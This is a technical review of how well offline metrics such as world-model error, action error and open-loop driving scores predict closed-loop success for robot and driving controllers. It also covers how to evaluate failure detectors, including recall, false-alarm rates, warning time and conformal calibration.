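Here s_j(t) is the true value of variable j at step t, ŝ_j(t) is the predicted value, and H is 10 steps. The weights w_j sum to 1 and are zero for the irrelevant variables. Giving all 12 variables equal weight produces the total error. The researchers could calculate exact weights from how much changing each variable alters the best achievable reward, but equal weights on the six relevant variables ranked the noisy models just as well.

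Some of the results below are for world models trained on data. Their planner looked two moves ahead, while the planner for the noisy models looked four.

| World model | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with noise on irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Exact, with noise mainly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |
| Learned, all 12 variables | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
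| Learned, relevant variables only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The first two models differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success rate was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design. Wang and colleagues prove that noise on irrelevant variables cannot change the planner's choice, because the planner scores a predicted state only by its relevant variables. The correlation of −0.25 also depends on how much irrelevant noise they added. At some settings, this noise multiplied the total error by 91 without affecting success. The correlation among ordinary world models could be much stronger.

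Noise on the relevant variables did no harm until it was large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong cell. Success was still 97% with noise of 0.1 cells, but fell to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3. Which variables mattered also depended on the task. Noise on a colour variable was harmless in the original task, but when the colour determined which of two goals was safe, the same noise reduced success from 97% to 82%.

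An agent that planned with one learned model never reached the goal, even though the model's average error was small on every relevant variable. The model was trained on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its squared error was at most 0.006 for each position coordinate and 0.070 for the carrying variable. A model trained on a better mix of data had a slightly higher carrying error, 0.080. But when the agent picked up the key, the carrying variable should have changed from 0 to 1, and the first model predicted 0.19. The planner required at least 0.5 to open the door, so it predicted that every plan through the door would fail. The agent wandered on the near side until time ran out. DRPE would not have revealed the cause either, because it also averages over all the recorded moves, and pickups are rare.

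Among the seven learned models in the main comparison, DRPE also ranked success no better than total error did. Both correlations were +0.43, which is the wrong sign. The model with the lowest DRPE succeeded only 4% of the time. Its training had ignored the irrelevant variables, so after a few steps its predicted states no longer resembled its training data.

An engineer also needs to know which variables matter, and nobody starts with a list of them for a robot with a camera. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant variables, and the measure did no better than total error. Counting a single irrelevant variable as relevant weakened the correlation among the noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

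### Discounting a noisy sensor

Engineers sometimes add noise to a robot's training data so the robot relies less on sensors that may be wrong. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) measured the effect on simulated robot arms, using policies trained on 200 human demonstrations per task. In the Can task, the arm picks up a can and puts it down elsewhere. Malili added random errors with a standard deviation s of 6, 12 or 24 mm to the can's recorded positions and left the demonstrators' actions unchanged.

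A policy has a second source of information about the can. The demonstrators could see it and steered towards it, so the position of the gripper in a recording also indicates where the can is. Malili calls this the proprioceptive anchor, after proprioception, the sense of one's own position. Let m be the anchor's estimate, with error variance V, and let Y be the sensor reading, with error variance s². A policy can combine the two as

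Ŵ = (1 − α)m + αY.

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is (1 − α)²V + α²s². Its derivative with respect to α is zero when

α = V / (V + s²),

so this weight gives the most accurate estimate. The noisier the sensor, the less the reading counts.

Diffusion policies on the Can task behaved as if the anchor's typical error were about 7 mm. With 12 mm of sensor noise, the formula gives α = 49/(49 + 144), or about 0.25, which matches Malili's measurement. A 10 mm error in the reading then moves the estimated position of the can by only 2.5 mm. Malili measured V once for each type of policy and task, at 12 mm of noise, and used it to predict α in ten new cases, with an average error of 0.025.

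In the recordings, a human who can see the can moves the arm, so the anchor provides independent evidence. When the policy moves the arm, the gripper's position reflects the policy's own earlier estimates. As a simplified case, suppose the sensor is always wrong by δ and the anchor at each decision equals the previous estimate. The error e in the estimate then follows

e(t+1) = (1 − α)e(t) + αδ.

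This is the error recursion from the theory of feedback, with λ = 1 − α. The error settles at αδ/α = δ, so a smaller α delays the full error but doesn't reduce it. With α = 0.25 and a sensor error of δ = 10 mm, the estimate is wrong by 2.5 mm after one decision and 9 mm after eight.

Malili gives a more general argument. Until the gripper touches the can, a robot whose readings are all wrong by δ receives the same inputs as one whose can is displaced by δ. A policy able to reach a displaced can will therefore also reach for the wrong place when the sensor has a constant error, whatever the policy's α.

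To test this, Malili ran 24 noise-trained policies with a constant 10 mm error in the readings. All of them shifted their aim by more than would be expected from α. Of the 15 that allowed a clear test, 8 followed the false reading fully and 7 followed it in part. Three of these seven were plain networks, and they responded just as weakly when the can really moved, so they were weakly responsive to any change in the reading rather than protected against false ones. Malili did not run that check on the other four, which were diffusion policies.

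Noise training also made the diffusion policies worse at the task. With exact readings, success on the Can task was 100% after training without noise, and 88%, 65% and 22% after training with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise. An offline test of sensitivity to sensor errors would have ranked these policies in the opposite order. None of the noise-trained diffusion policies did better than the ones trained without noise, even when the readings were noisy. Plain networks were less affected. On a second task, fitting a nut onto a peg, noise training raised their success with noisy readings by 17 to 30 percentage points.

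### An accurate readout that barely responds

Vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, can have a similar problem. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) trained linear readouts on the internal features of two such models to estimate how far a simulated drawer was open. On ordinary recordings of the task, the estimates were off by about 6 mm for one model and 4 mm for the other. When the researchers moved the drawer between six positions, from closed to 16 cm open, while the arm stayed still, the average error rose to about 75 mm.

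They also measured the gain, which is the change in the estimate divided by the real change in the drawer's position. An accurate readout has a gain of 1. These two readouts had gains of 0.18 and 0.15, so opening the drawer by 16 cm changed the estimates by less than 3 cm.

In ordinary recordings, the drawer opens as the arm pulls it. Kim and colleagues predicted the drawer's position to within about 1.5 mm from only the time and the arm's position, without using images. A readout can therefore score well on such recordings while responding mostly to the arm. The experiment doesn't prove that these readouts do so. The test images also combined arm and drawer positions that rarely occur together in training, which may explain some of the error.

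The researchers next replaced 36 ordinary training images with 36 in which they had set the drawer and arm separately, at the same drawer positions. For one model, the error on separately arranged scenes fell from 53 to 26 mm, while the error on ordinary recordings rose from 37 to 53 mm. An engineer who compared the two readouts on ordinary recordings would have chosen the one that responded less well to the drawer.

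The pattern did not hold for every object. For a mug that could move freely, the error was already 128 mm on ordinary recordings. The readouts are also only probes, and the policy may not use the same information to choose its actions. In a stove task, the policy nearly always succeeded even though a readout had a gain of about 0.01.

Kim and colleagues also compared readout error with the success of a policy that opens drawers. Turning the arm's first joint by 0.12 radians before a run reduced the average error over the run from 39 to 31 mm, but successes fell from 106 to 52 out of 128. The new arm position may simply have made the drawer harder to reach.

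In ordinary runs, lower error went with more success (correlation −0.81). However, this error was averaged over the whole run, including the time after things had gone wrong. In a smaller set of 20 runs, seven failed, and all seven ended with the drawer shut while the readout showed it about 10 to 12.5 cm open. At step 40, the average error was smaller in the runs that later failed (3.0 mm) than in those that succeeded (5.9 mm).

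### Offline measures that forecast success

DRPE, the Jacobian error and the gain all depend on which errors a model makes as well as how large they are. Two of the studies tested whether such measures could predict the results of new closed-loop runs.

Malili trained new diffusion policies on the Can task with 9 and 18 mm of noise and measured α for each. Malili then used a curve fitted to the earlier policies to forecast success from α, and recorded the forecasts before running the new policies. The forecasts were 76.0% and 40.2%, and the actual success rates were 75.8% and 37.5%, each over 120 runs. But the amount of training noise predicts success equally well, giving 74.7% and 39.7% without measuring α. More noise also lowers α, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of α from that of noise. Malili suggests comparing policies that have the same training noise but different values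 of α, for instance policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations. Fitting the curve required closed-loop runs of the earlier policies, so this method reduces the need for such runs but does not eliminate it.

Kim and colleagues forecast the probability that a drawer-opening run would fail, using only measurements from before the run. They scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Predicting the overall failure rate of 32% every time would score 0.216. A forecast based on the initial readout error and the positions of the arm and drawer scored 0.182. Adding measures of how the readout responded to separate changes in the drawer and the arm lowered the score to 0.171. Adding the average prediction error on the same test images instead lowered it to 0.176, and the difference between 0.171 and 0.176 could be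 due to chance. Average prediction error can therefore help forecast failures if engineers measure it on images in which the drawer and arm move separately.

Some researchers adapt a model's training to suit the controller. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near the best path through the cartpole task, which helped when data were scarce but required them to know that path in advance. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) first trains a building model for prediction, then trains it jointly with the controller. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) keeps prediction as the goal but scores it over many steps, because planners use models to predict many steps ahead.

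Choosing the weights is difficult even in a small world. When Wang and colleagues gave the relevant variables more weight in training, success fell from 75% to 35%. Giving more weight to the moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door resulted in 79% success, but that gain is too small to distinguish from chance with five trained models of each kind.

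## Do offline scores predict closed-loop success? Evidence across trained models

In practice, engineers train several versions of a controller, score them all on held-out recordings and try only the best few on the machine. This works if the offline ranking resembles the closed-loop ranking. Researchers can check this by scoring many trained models offline, running them all in closed loop, and calculating the rank correlation between the two sets of results. If the offline score measures error, a correlation of −1 means that models with lower error are always more successful in closed loop.

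Codevilla and colleagues did this for driving networks in 2018. They found that two networks with the same prediction error could drive very differently, although a better choice of validation data and error measure strengthened the link. In 2021, the robomimic study of robot arms looked at checkpoints, the copies of a network that engineers save during training. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the training objective computed on held-out demonstrations, could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best checkpoint, as Cowling (2026) recounts in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*

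A driving planner outputs the path that the car should follow for the next few seconds, and its usual offline score is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dauner and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between this distance and closed-loop driving on the nuPlan benchmark, and that the top open-loop entry in the 2023 nuPlan competition drove poorly.

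The recordings were part of the problem. On nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, a small network given only the car's own motion could score as well as the best planners. *LaWanle* (2026) explains that distance scores on nuScenes reward a model for continuing the car's present motion. It also reports that two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of simulated runs modelled on Euro NCAP crash tests, in which another vehicle is stopped, oncoming or crossing. *NeuroNCAP*, which introduced a simulator for such tests, found critical flaws in planners that did very well in open-loop evaluation on ordinary driving.

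### Four kinds of policy on a real arm

In Cowling's own study, a low-cost robot arm had to pick out a green ball from two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study reused policies from *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), Cowling's earlier study of how success grows with the amount of training data. There were four types of policy: ACT, which predicts chunks of actions directly; Diffusion Policy; and two pretrained vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0.5. Cowling trained each type on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, usually several times with different random seeds.

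The offline score, action error, was the average difference between the policy's joint commands and the demonstrator's on 25 held-out demonstrations. Cowling compared it with the results of 930 runs by 82 checkpoints. Each run started from rest with the balls in one of ten arrangements. Diffusion Policy has two rows in the table below because Cowling also trained it on trimmed demonstrations, which omit the idle time before the demonstrator's first movement.

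| Policy | Checkpoints | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints with equal numbers of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

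Within each type, checkpoints with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of demonstrations would have predicted success about as well. For the fourth column, Cowling simulated results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on how many demonstrations it was trained on. The simulated correlations were close to the real ones. More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate, so error and success would be correlated even if error carried no further information about success.

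The test in the last column found no further information, but it is weak. Most checkpoints had only ten runs, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and noise could hide a modest link. The SmolVLA results are more informative. Four copies trained on the same 200 demonstrations left the rest position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, while their action errors differed by only about 1%.

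Error on the training demonstrations was misleading for comparing datasets. A network can almost memorise 12 demonstrations, so the policies trained on the least data had the lowest training loss and the lowest success rates.

### The arm that stayed still

Across policy types, lower offline error generally went with lower success. Among the five rows of the table, at 200 demonstrations each, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. Five items in random order would match or exceed that about 4% of the time, and two of the five are versions of the same policy, so the correlation deserves little weight and the individual failures are more informative.

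Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its rest position. SmolVLA failed this way in 47% of its runs, trimmed Diffusion Policy in 9%, and ACT and π0.5 in none.

No held-out demonstration can show this failure to start, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The recordings do include idle time at the start, but holding still is correct there, so a policy that never starts gets those images right. When Cowling removed the idle time from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The policies trained on trimmed data scored slightly worse offline, but their held-out recordings were trimmed too, so the offline scores aren't strictly comparable.

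Lighting also contributed, as the room was dimmer during the test runs than during the demonstrations. The same untrimmed Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 2 of 50 runs in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Held-out recordings made in the original lighting cannot show how a policy responds to dimmer light either.

Once the arm moved, error predicted success much better. For SmolVLA, error had a correlation of −0.81 with success among runs that started, but only −0.18 with whether a run started. The −0.81 again comes from models trained on different numbers of demonstrations, which may explain much of it.

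### Errors measured over different lengths of time

The reversed ranking is partly due to how the policies were scored. Cowling scored each policy over the actions that the arm carries out before the policy predicts again: 24 for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. At 30 actions a second, these take 0.8, 1.7 and 3.3 seconds. A demonstrator's movements are harder to predict three seconds ahead than half a second ahead, so ACT would tend to have a higher average error even if it predicted each moment as well as the other policies did. ACT did have the highest error, yet it succeeded in 37 of 40 runs when trained on 100 demonstrations.

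Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same scoring horizon, so theirs are the only errors that can be compared fairly between policy types. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Among runs in which the policy started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%. The errors were therefore consistent with the two policies being about equally good at the task once moving, but did not reveal that SmolVLA often did not move.

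The choice of offline score matters too. The validation loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA measures how well the network removes artificial noise from a recorded action sequence, averaged over all noise levels. During training, this loss rose to two to five times its first value, while action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have selected one from a tenth of the way through every run, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the arm, so it isn't known whether success improved along with action error. In a 2024 simulation experiment by Barannikov, Diffusion Policy's success improved while its validation loss rose.

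### Distance scores and safety scores for driving

Wang, Jiang and colleagues asked whether a better offline score could fix the problem that Dauner's group found. They collected published results for planners that had been tested in both open loop and closed loop. The closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, where other vehicles react to the planner's car. Its Driving Score is the percentage of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and averaged over the routes.

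For seven planners, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between the Driving Score and the distance from the human driver's path. The seven pairs of values printed in the paper give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Excluding only TCP, which had both the largest distance and the lowest Driving Score, makes the correlation positive, at +0.37.

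The newer offline benchmark, NAVSIM, scores consequences instead of distance. The planner sees a recorded moment and plans once. A simulator then carries out the four-second plan while the other traffic follows its recorded paths. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12,

where NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time to avoid a collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. This is still an open-loop test. For eight planners, the NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score.

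NAVSIM ranked three pairs of planners in the wrong order. SafeDrive scored higher than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 but drove worse than both, and DriveSuprim ranked above SparseDriveV2 on NAVSIM but below it on Bench2Drive.

| Planner | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | NAVSIM score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
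| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |

Wang, Jiang and colleagues blame excessive caution, arguing that SafeDrive avoids collisions so carefully that it is penalized on Bench2Drive for driving too slowly and running out of time. They also point out that progress was the best single predictor of the Driving Score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so that score barely distinguishes them.

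Their data don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the planners that overtook it. The version of the Driving Score used for these eight planners also leaves out the penalty for slow driving and reports it separately. In all three inversions, the planner that drove worse had scored higher on every component in the table, so no reweighting of these components could put the pairs in the right order. The cause may be something NAVSIM doesn't test, such as how other drivers react, how a planned path is converted into steering and throttle, or how small errors build up over a whole route.

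### How much eight planners can show

With eight planners, a correlation of 0.90 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.98. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three more planners with both scores. Adding them lowers the correlation to about 0.63, mostly because one of them, EvaDrive, has the highest NAVSIM score of the eleven, 94.9, but a Driving Score of only 65. The correlation can therefore change easily with the choice of planners, but 0.63 isn't a corrected value, because Wang, Jiang and colleagues left out planners whose two results came from different configurations, and the three added ones may include such cases.

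Closed-loop scores are noisy as well. The same model's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and two of the seven gaps between neighbouring planners in the closed-loop ranking are smaller than that. The planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Newer planners may be better at everything, which would produce a correlation between offline and closed-loop scores, much as the number of demonstrations did on Cowling's arm. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that progress in planner design is hard to interpret without consistent benchmarks.

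The published tables do support the narrower conclusion that scoring a plan's consequences can work better than scoring its distance from the human path. For the three planners that appear in both comparisons by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, ranking by distance exactly reverses the closed-loop order, while ranking by NAVSIM score matches it. The tables don't show whether a planner with a NAVSIM score of 92 will drive better than one with 91. Yang and colleagues note that recent planners' scores are now so close that such differences are hard to separate from random variation.

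### Larger models and fewer failures

The best evidence that offline and closed-loop results can agree comes from the self-driving company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one design, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models predicted how the car and nearby road users would move over the next 11 seconds. As the researchers increased training computation, model size and data together, the logarithmic loss and the distance between predicted and real paths both fell steadily.

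They then adapted models of different sizes to follow a route and ran them in closed loop for 30 simulated seconds at a time, among both recorded and reactive traffic. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures also fell steadily as training computation increased, and the researchers concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

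They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective at once. Their study holds the design and the objective fixed, but it relates both the loss and the failures to computation rather than directly to each other. Like the number of demonstrations in Cowling's study, computation can improve both results together, so this doesn't show whether the loss can be used to pick the better of two models trained with equal computation. The definition of failure also makes the loss and the failures more likely to agree, since a model that imitates human progress more closely both predicts better and fails less. And the researchers used closed-loop runs to adjust each model's assertiveness before counting its failures, so they didn't rely on offline scores alone.

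Closed-loop results also improved with more training data in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which trained one type of driving model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning. The imitation models' gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

### Five planners at Beijing intersections

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found partial agreement between offline and closed-loop scores across different planner designs. They rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in the CARLA simulator and filled them with traffic recorded by roadside cameras. They trained five planners on the same 400 clips, then tested each one offline and in closed loop on the same validation scenes.

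| Planner | Average distance from expert path | Routes completed without a collision or violation | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% | 62 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% | 61 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% | 78 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% | 48 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% | 29 |

The offline test correctly identified the two weakest planners. AD-MLP, which sees only the car's own past motion, had done well on nuScenes, where most driving is fairly straight, but its distance here was several times larger than any other planner's. Yu and colleagues argue that open-loop tests remain useful if the recorded scenes are varied and difficult enough. But among the top three planners, whose distances differ by less than 20 cm, the one with the largest distance drove best.

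They also tested checkpoints saved while UniAD was training. The distance followed a different trend from closed-loop success, though it changed little. The offline collision rate moved with success but fluctuated much more.

Some of the disagreement may come from the simulator, where the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. In one failed run, VAD pulled away too slowly and the car behind drove into it. A real driver would probably have braked. The software around the network also matters. TCP outputs both a path and direct steering and throttle commands. It completed 25.5% of routes when it followed only its path, 3% when it used only its direct commands, and 10% with its standard combination of the two.

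### Runs that outlast the plan

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, tested how the length of a run affects the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores. They took planners trained for NAVSIM and ran them in closed loop in a separate simulator. The correlation dropped sharply once runs lasted longer than the period that a single plan covers. Distribution shift is a plausible reason, since most plans in a longer run start from states that the car reached through its own earlier plans. The result rests on a handful of planners, so the trend is more reliable than any particular correlation.

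They separated two causes. The first is unfamiliar camera images, a problem unrelated to feedback. When they changed only the source of the images and kept the car's motion the same, the planners' paths became much less accurate. A learned correction to the network's features recovered most of the lost accuracy. So when a model scores well on real recordings and then fails in a simulator, some of the failure may be due to the graphics.

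The second cause, which the researchers consider the main one, is that training rewards a good match over the entire planned path, while a car drives only the beginning of each plan before making another. To reduce this mismatch, they added a method for choosing among a planner's candidate paths and a rule that keeps the previous plan unless a new one is clearly better. Together with the image correction, these changes raised the driving scores of three planners in reactive traffic from 45 to 63, from 32 to 54 and from 60 to 79, without any retraining. Closed-loop results thus depend heavily on software that an offline score for the trained network doesn't cover.

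### Scaling one model and comparing several

Offline error can remain correlated with closed-loop stability as one design is scaled up, even if the correlation disappears across different designs. The scalar machine from the theory of feedback shows why. It follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and the expert applies u = −0.7x. Suppose every model in one family applies u = −(0.7 − c)x, and more training data makes c smaller. The prediction error is c|x|, and the closed loop multiplies the deviation by 0.5 + c at each step. With c at 0.55, 0.3 and 0.1, the multiplier is 1.05, 0.8 and 0.6. Models with lower error have more stable loops, so an offline test on the expert's recordings ranks the whole family correctly.

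The model with c = 0.55 is controller B. Controller A, from another family, is the safe one but has the larger error, so the same test ranks the two in the wrong order.

Real models fit this picture less neatly, but Waymo's results look like a single family with a shrinking c, while the seven planners compared by distance come from many families. Offline error also needs a wide range of ability among the models to correlate with closed-loop success. It easily separated AD-MLP from UniAD but not UniAD from VAD. On Cowling's arm, it followed the change from 12 to 200 demonstrations but not the differences between seeds.

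The ranking can fail even within one family if some models have a fault that never appears in the recordings, as the SmolVLA copies did. Cowling therefore recommends using held-out action error to decide when to stop training and to find broken training runs, but not to choose between seeds or types of policy. Cowling also proposes an offline test for policies that leave the arm still. Engineers would show each policy the opening images of held-out demonstrations, with the arm at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within the first second. Nobody has yet compared the results of such a test with how often each policy starts moving the real arm.

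## How to evaluate a failure detector

Offline scores often can't show which controllers will fail, so engineers may add a failure detector. The detector's own score depends heavily on how researchers test it. A detector with 95% recall might prevent most crashes or none, depending on what counted as a failure, how early the alarms came and what the machine did in response.

### What counts as a correct alarm

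To decide whether an alarm was right, researchers need a label for each frame, state or run. The easiest way to get labels is to set an error threshold and count a frame as a failure if the model's output is wrong by more than that amount. Any recording with correct answers provides thousands of these labels without requiring a crash. But a detector that matches them perfectly has only learned to find errors, including harmless ones. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that tests of classifier monitors usually treat every misclassification as equally harmful, and that researchers rarely state such assumptions.

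The outcome of a rollout is closer to what engineers care about. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) labels each completed run of a drone or robot arm a success or a failure. Each label requires a full run, and outside simulation a failure can break the machine. The label also doesn't show when the run went wrong. If an arm works well for 150 steps and then drops a cup, an alarm at step 3 counts as correct. Researchers may also have to choose the cutoff between success and failure, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does with a threshold on the score a robot has reached by the end of its run.

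Some labels come from people, as in *ValueFormer* (2026), which uses the moments when a human operator took over from the robot. The paper notes that a test on these labels measures agreement with the operator rather than an independent notion of failure. If the operator takes over too early, a detector that is equally overcautious scores well.

A backward reachable tube labels every state, so an alarm at step 3 is correct only if the machine was already heading for failure. These labels take a lot of computation, as the taxiing study showed, and are only as accurate as the model of the machine. They also assume that the same controller keeps running, so they don't show whether a fallback could still prevent the failure.

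### Frames, runs and rare failures

If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step and false alarms at different steps are independent, a safe run of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finishing without a false alarm. The detector would therefore interrupt about 63% of such runs. To interrupt only 5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per step.

Consecutive camera images look alike, so in practice false alarms tend to come in bursts. If each burst lasts 20 steps, the same rate of 0.1% per step produces one burst in every 20 runs, and the detector interrupts only about 5% of safe runs. Engineers can't calculate the per-run rate from the per-step rate without knowing how the alarms cluster, so it is better to count runs directly. Farid, Snyder and colleagues count a false alarm when the detector raises at least one alarm in a successful run, and a caught failure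 when it raises at least one before the robot fails. *ValueFormer* instead compares detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5% of frames, which could mean far more or fewer than 5% of runs.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct also depends on how often the controller fails. If 200 of 10,000 runs fail, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate on safe runs catches 190 failures and interrupts 490 safe runs, so only 28% of its 680 alarms are correct. If 1,000 of the runs failed, 68% of its alarms would be correct. A test with many failures can therefore make alarms look more reliable than they will be on a controller that rarely fails.

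Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. The detector in this example is right on 9,500 of the 10,000 runs, while one that never raises an alarm is right on 9,800. Farid, Snyder and colleagues show that training for accuracy can also favor a detector that never warns. In their example, a detector sees a number o, drawn evenly from −1 to 1, and the machine fails if o plus hidden noise drawn the same way reaches 1. The machine fails 12.5% of the time, but even at the highest possible o, the chance of failure is only 50%, so the most accurate detector never warns. They therefore also train detectors with separate weights for missed failures and false alarms.

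Even the right measure is imprecise when there are few test runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested a detector on a real robot at a stove, with 11 failed runs and 8 successful ones. The detector raised a false alarm in one of the successful runs, a rate of 13%, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%.

### One threshold or all of them

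A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as a detector's alarm threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen safe run, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means the detector ranks runs no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means some threshold separates all failed runs from all safe runs.

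The area under the ROC curve includes thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose detector P ranks 80% of failures above every safe run and scores the rest like ordinary safe runs. Detector Q ranks every failure above 80% of the safe runs, but can't tell the failures from the other 20%. Both have an area of 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, P catches 80% of failures and Q catches 5%. If engineers can accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, Q catches every failure and P catches 84%.

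Researchers should also fix the threshold before they see the test runs. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for several robot monitors to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. On new runs, one monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25% and another's averaged 26.5%, even though the second monitor ranked failures well.

### Alarms that come too late

A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 3 seconds and 22.5 metres to stop. If an alarm comes 2 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle at its current speed, the obstacle is 30 metres away, and a car that brakes at once stops 7.5 metres short. A half-second delay before braking uses up that margin. If the hazard is instead another car approaching at 15 m/s, the same warning is too late. Even if the first car brakes at once, the two collide after about 2.5 seconds, before it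 has stopped.

The required warning time therefore depends on the machine, the hazard and the fallback. The drone used by Farid, Snyder and colleagues takes about half a second to stop and receives 20 images a second, so the detector has to predict a crash at least 10 images ahead. Many tests set no minimum warning time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* counts a failure as caught if the detector warns at any step, and reports the time of the first warning separately.

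Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured when it becomes too late to act in simulated robot-arm tasks. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every few steps, then restored each saved state several times. The policy then either continued or first carried out a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and drew back. A state counted as recoverable if at least one option had an estimated success rate of 50% or more.

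For one policy, 34 of 66 failed runs contained a recoverable state. In the other 32, no detector could have helped by triggering either of these two responses. The last recoverable state came at a median of step 64 in runs of 220 steps, while one monitor's alarms in failed runs came at step 133 on average. An alarm at a random step would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the chance to recover ended so early, so the late alarms don't prove that the monitor's timing was unusually poor.

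### Calibrating recall from past failures

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed recall from a modest number of failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems. Their detector gives each situation a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, where a low score means danger. With 99 failures, engineers can guarantee 95% recall as follows:

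1. Collect 99 failures that played no part in training the detector, and compute the safety score of each.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
3. Raise an alarm in a new situation if its score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee requires the new failure to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 failures is equally likely. If no scores are tied, the new failure's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th. The detector raises an alarm if the score is among the 95 smallest, which has a probability of 95/100. For n old failures and an allowed miss rate ε, the threshold is the kth smallest old score, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up.

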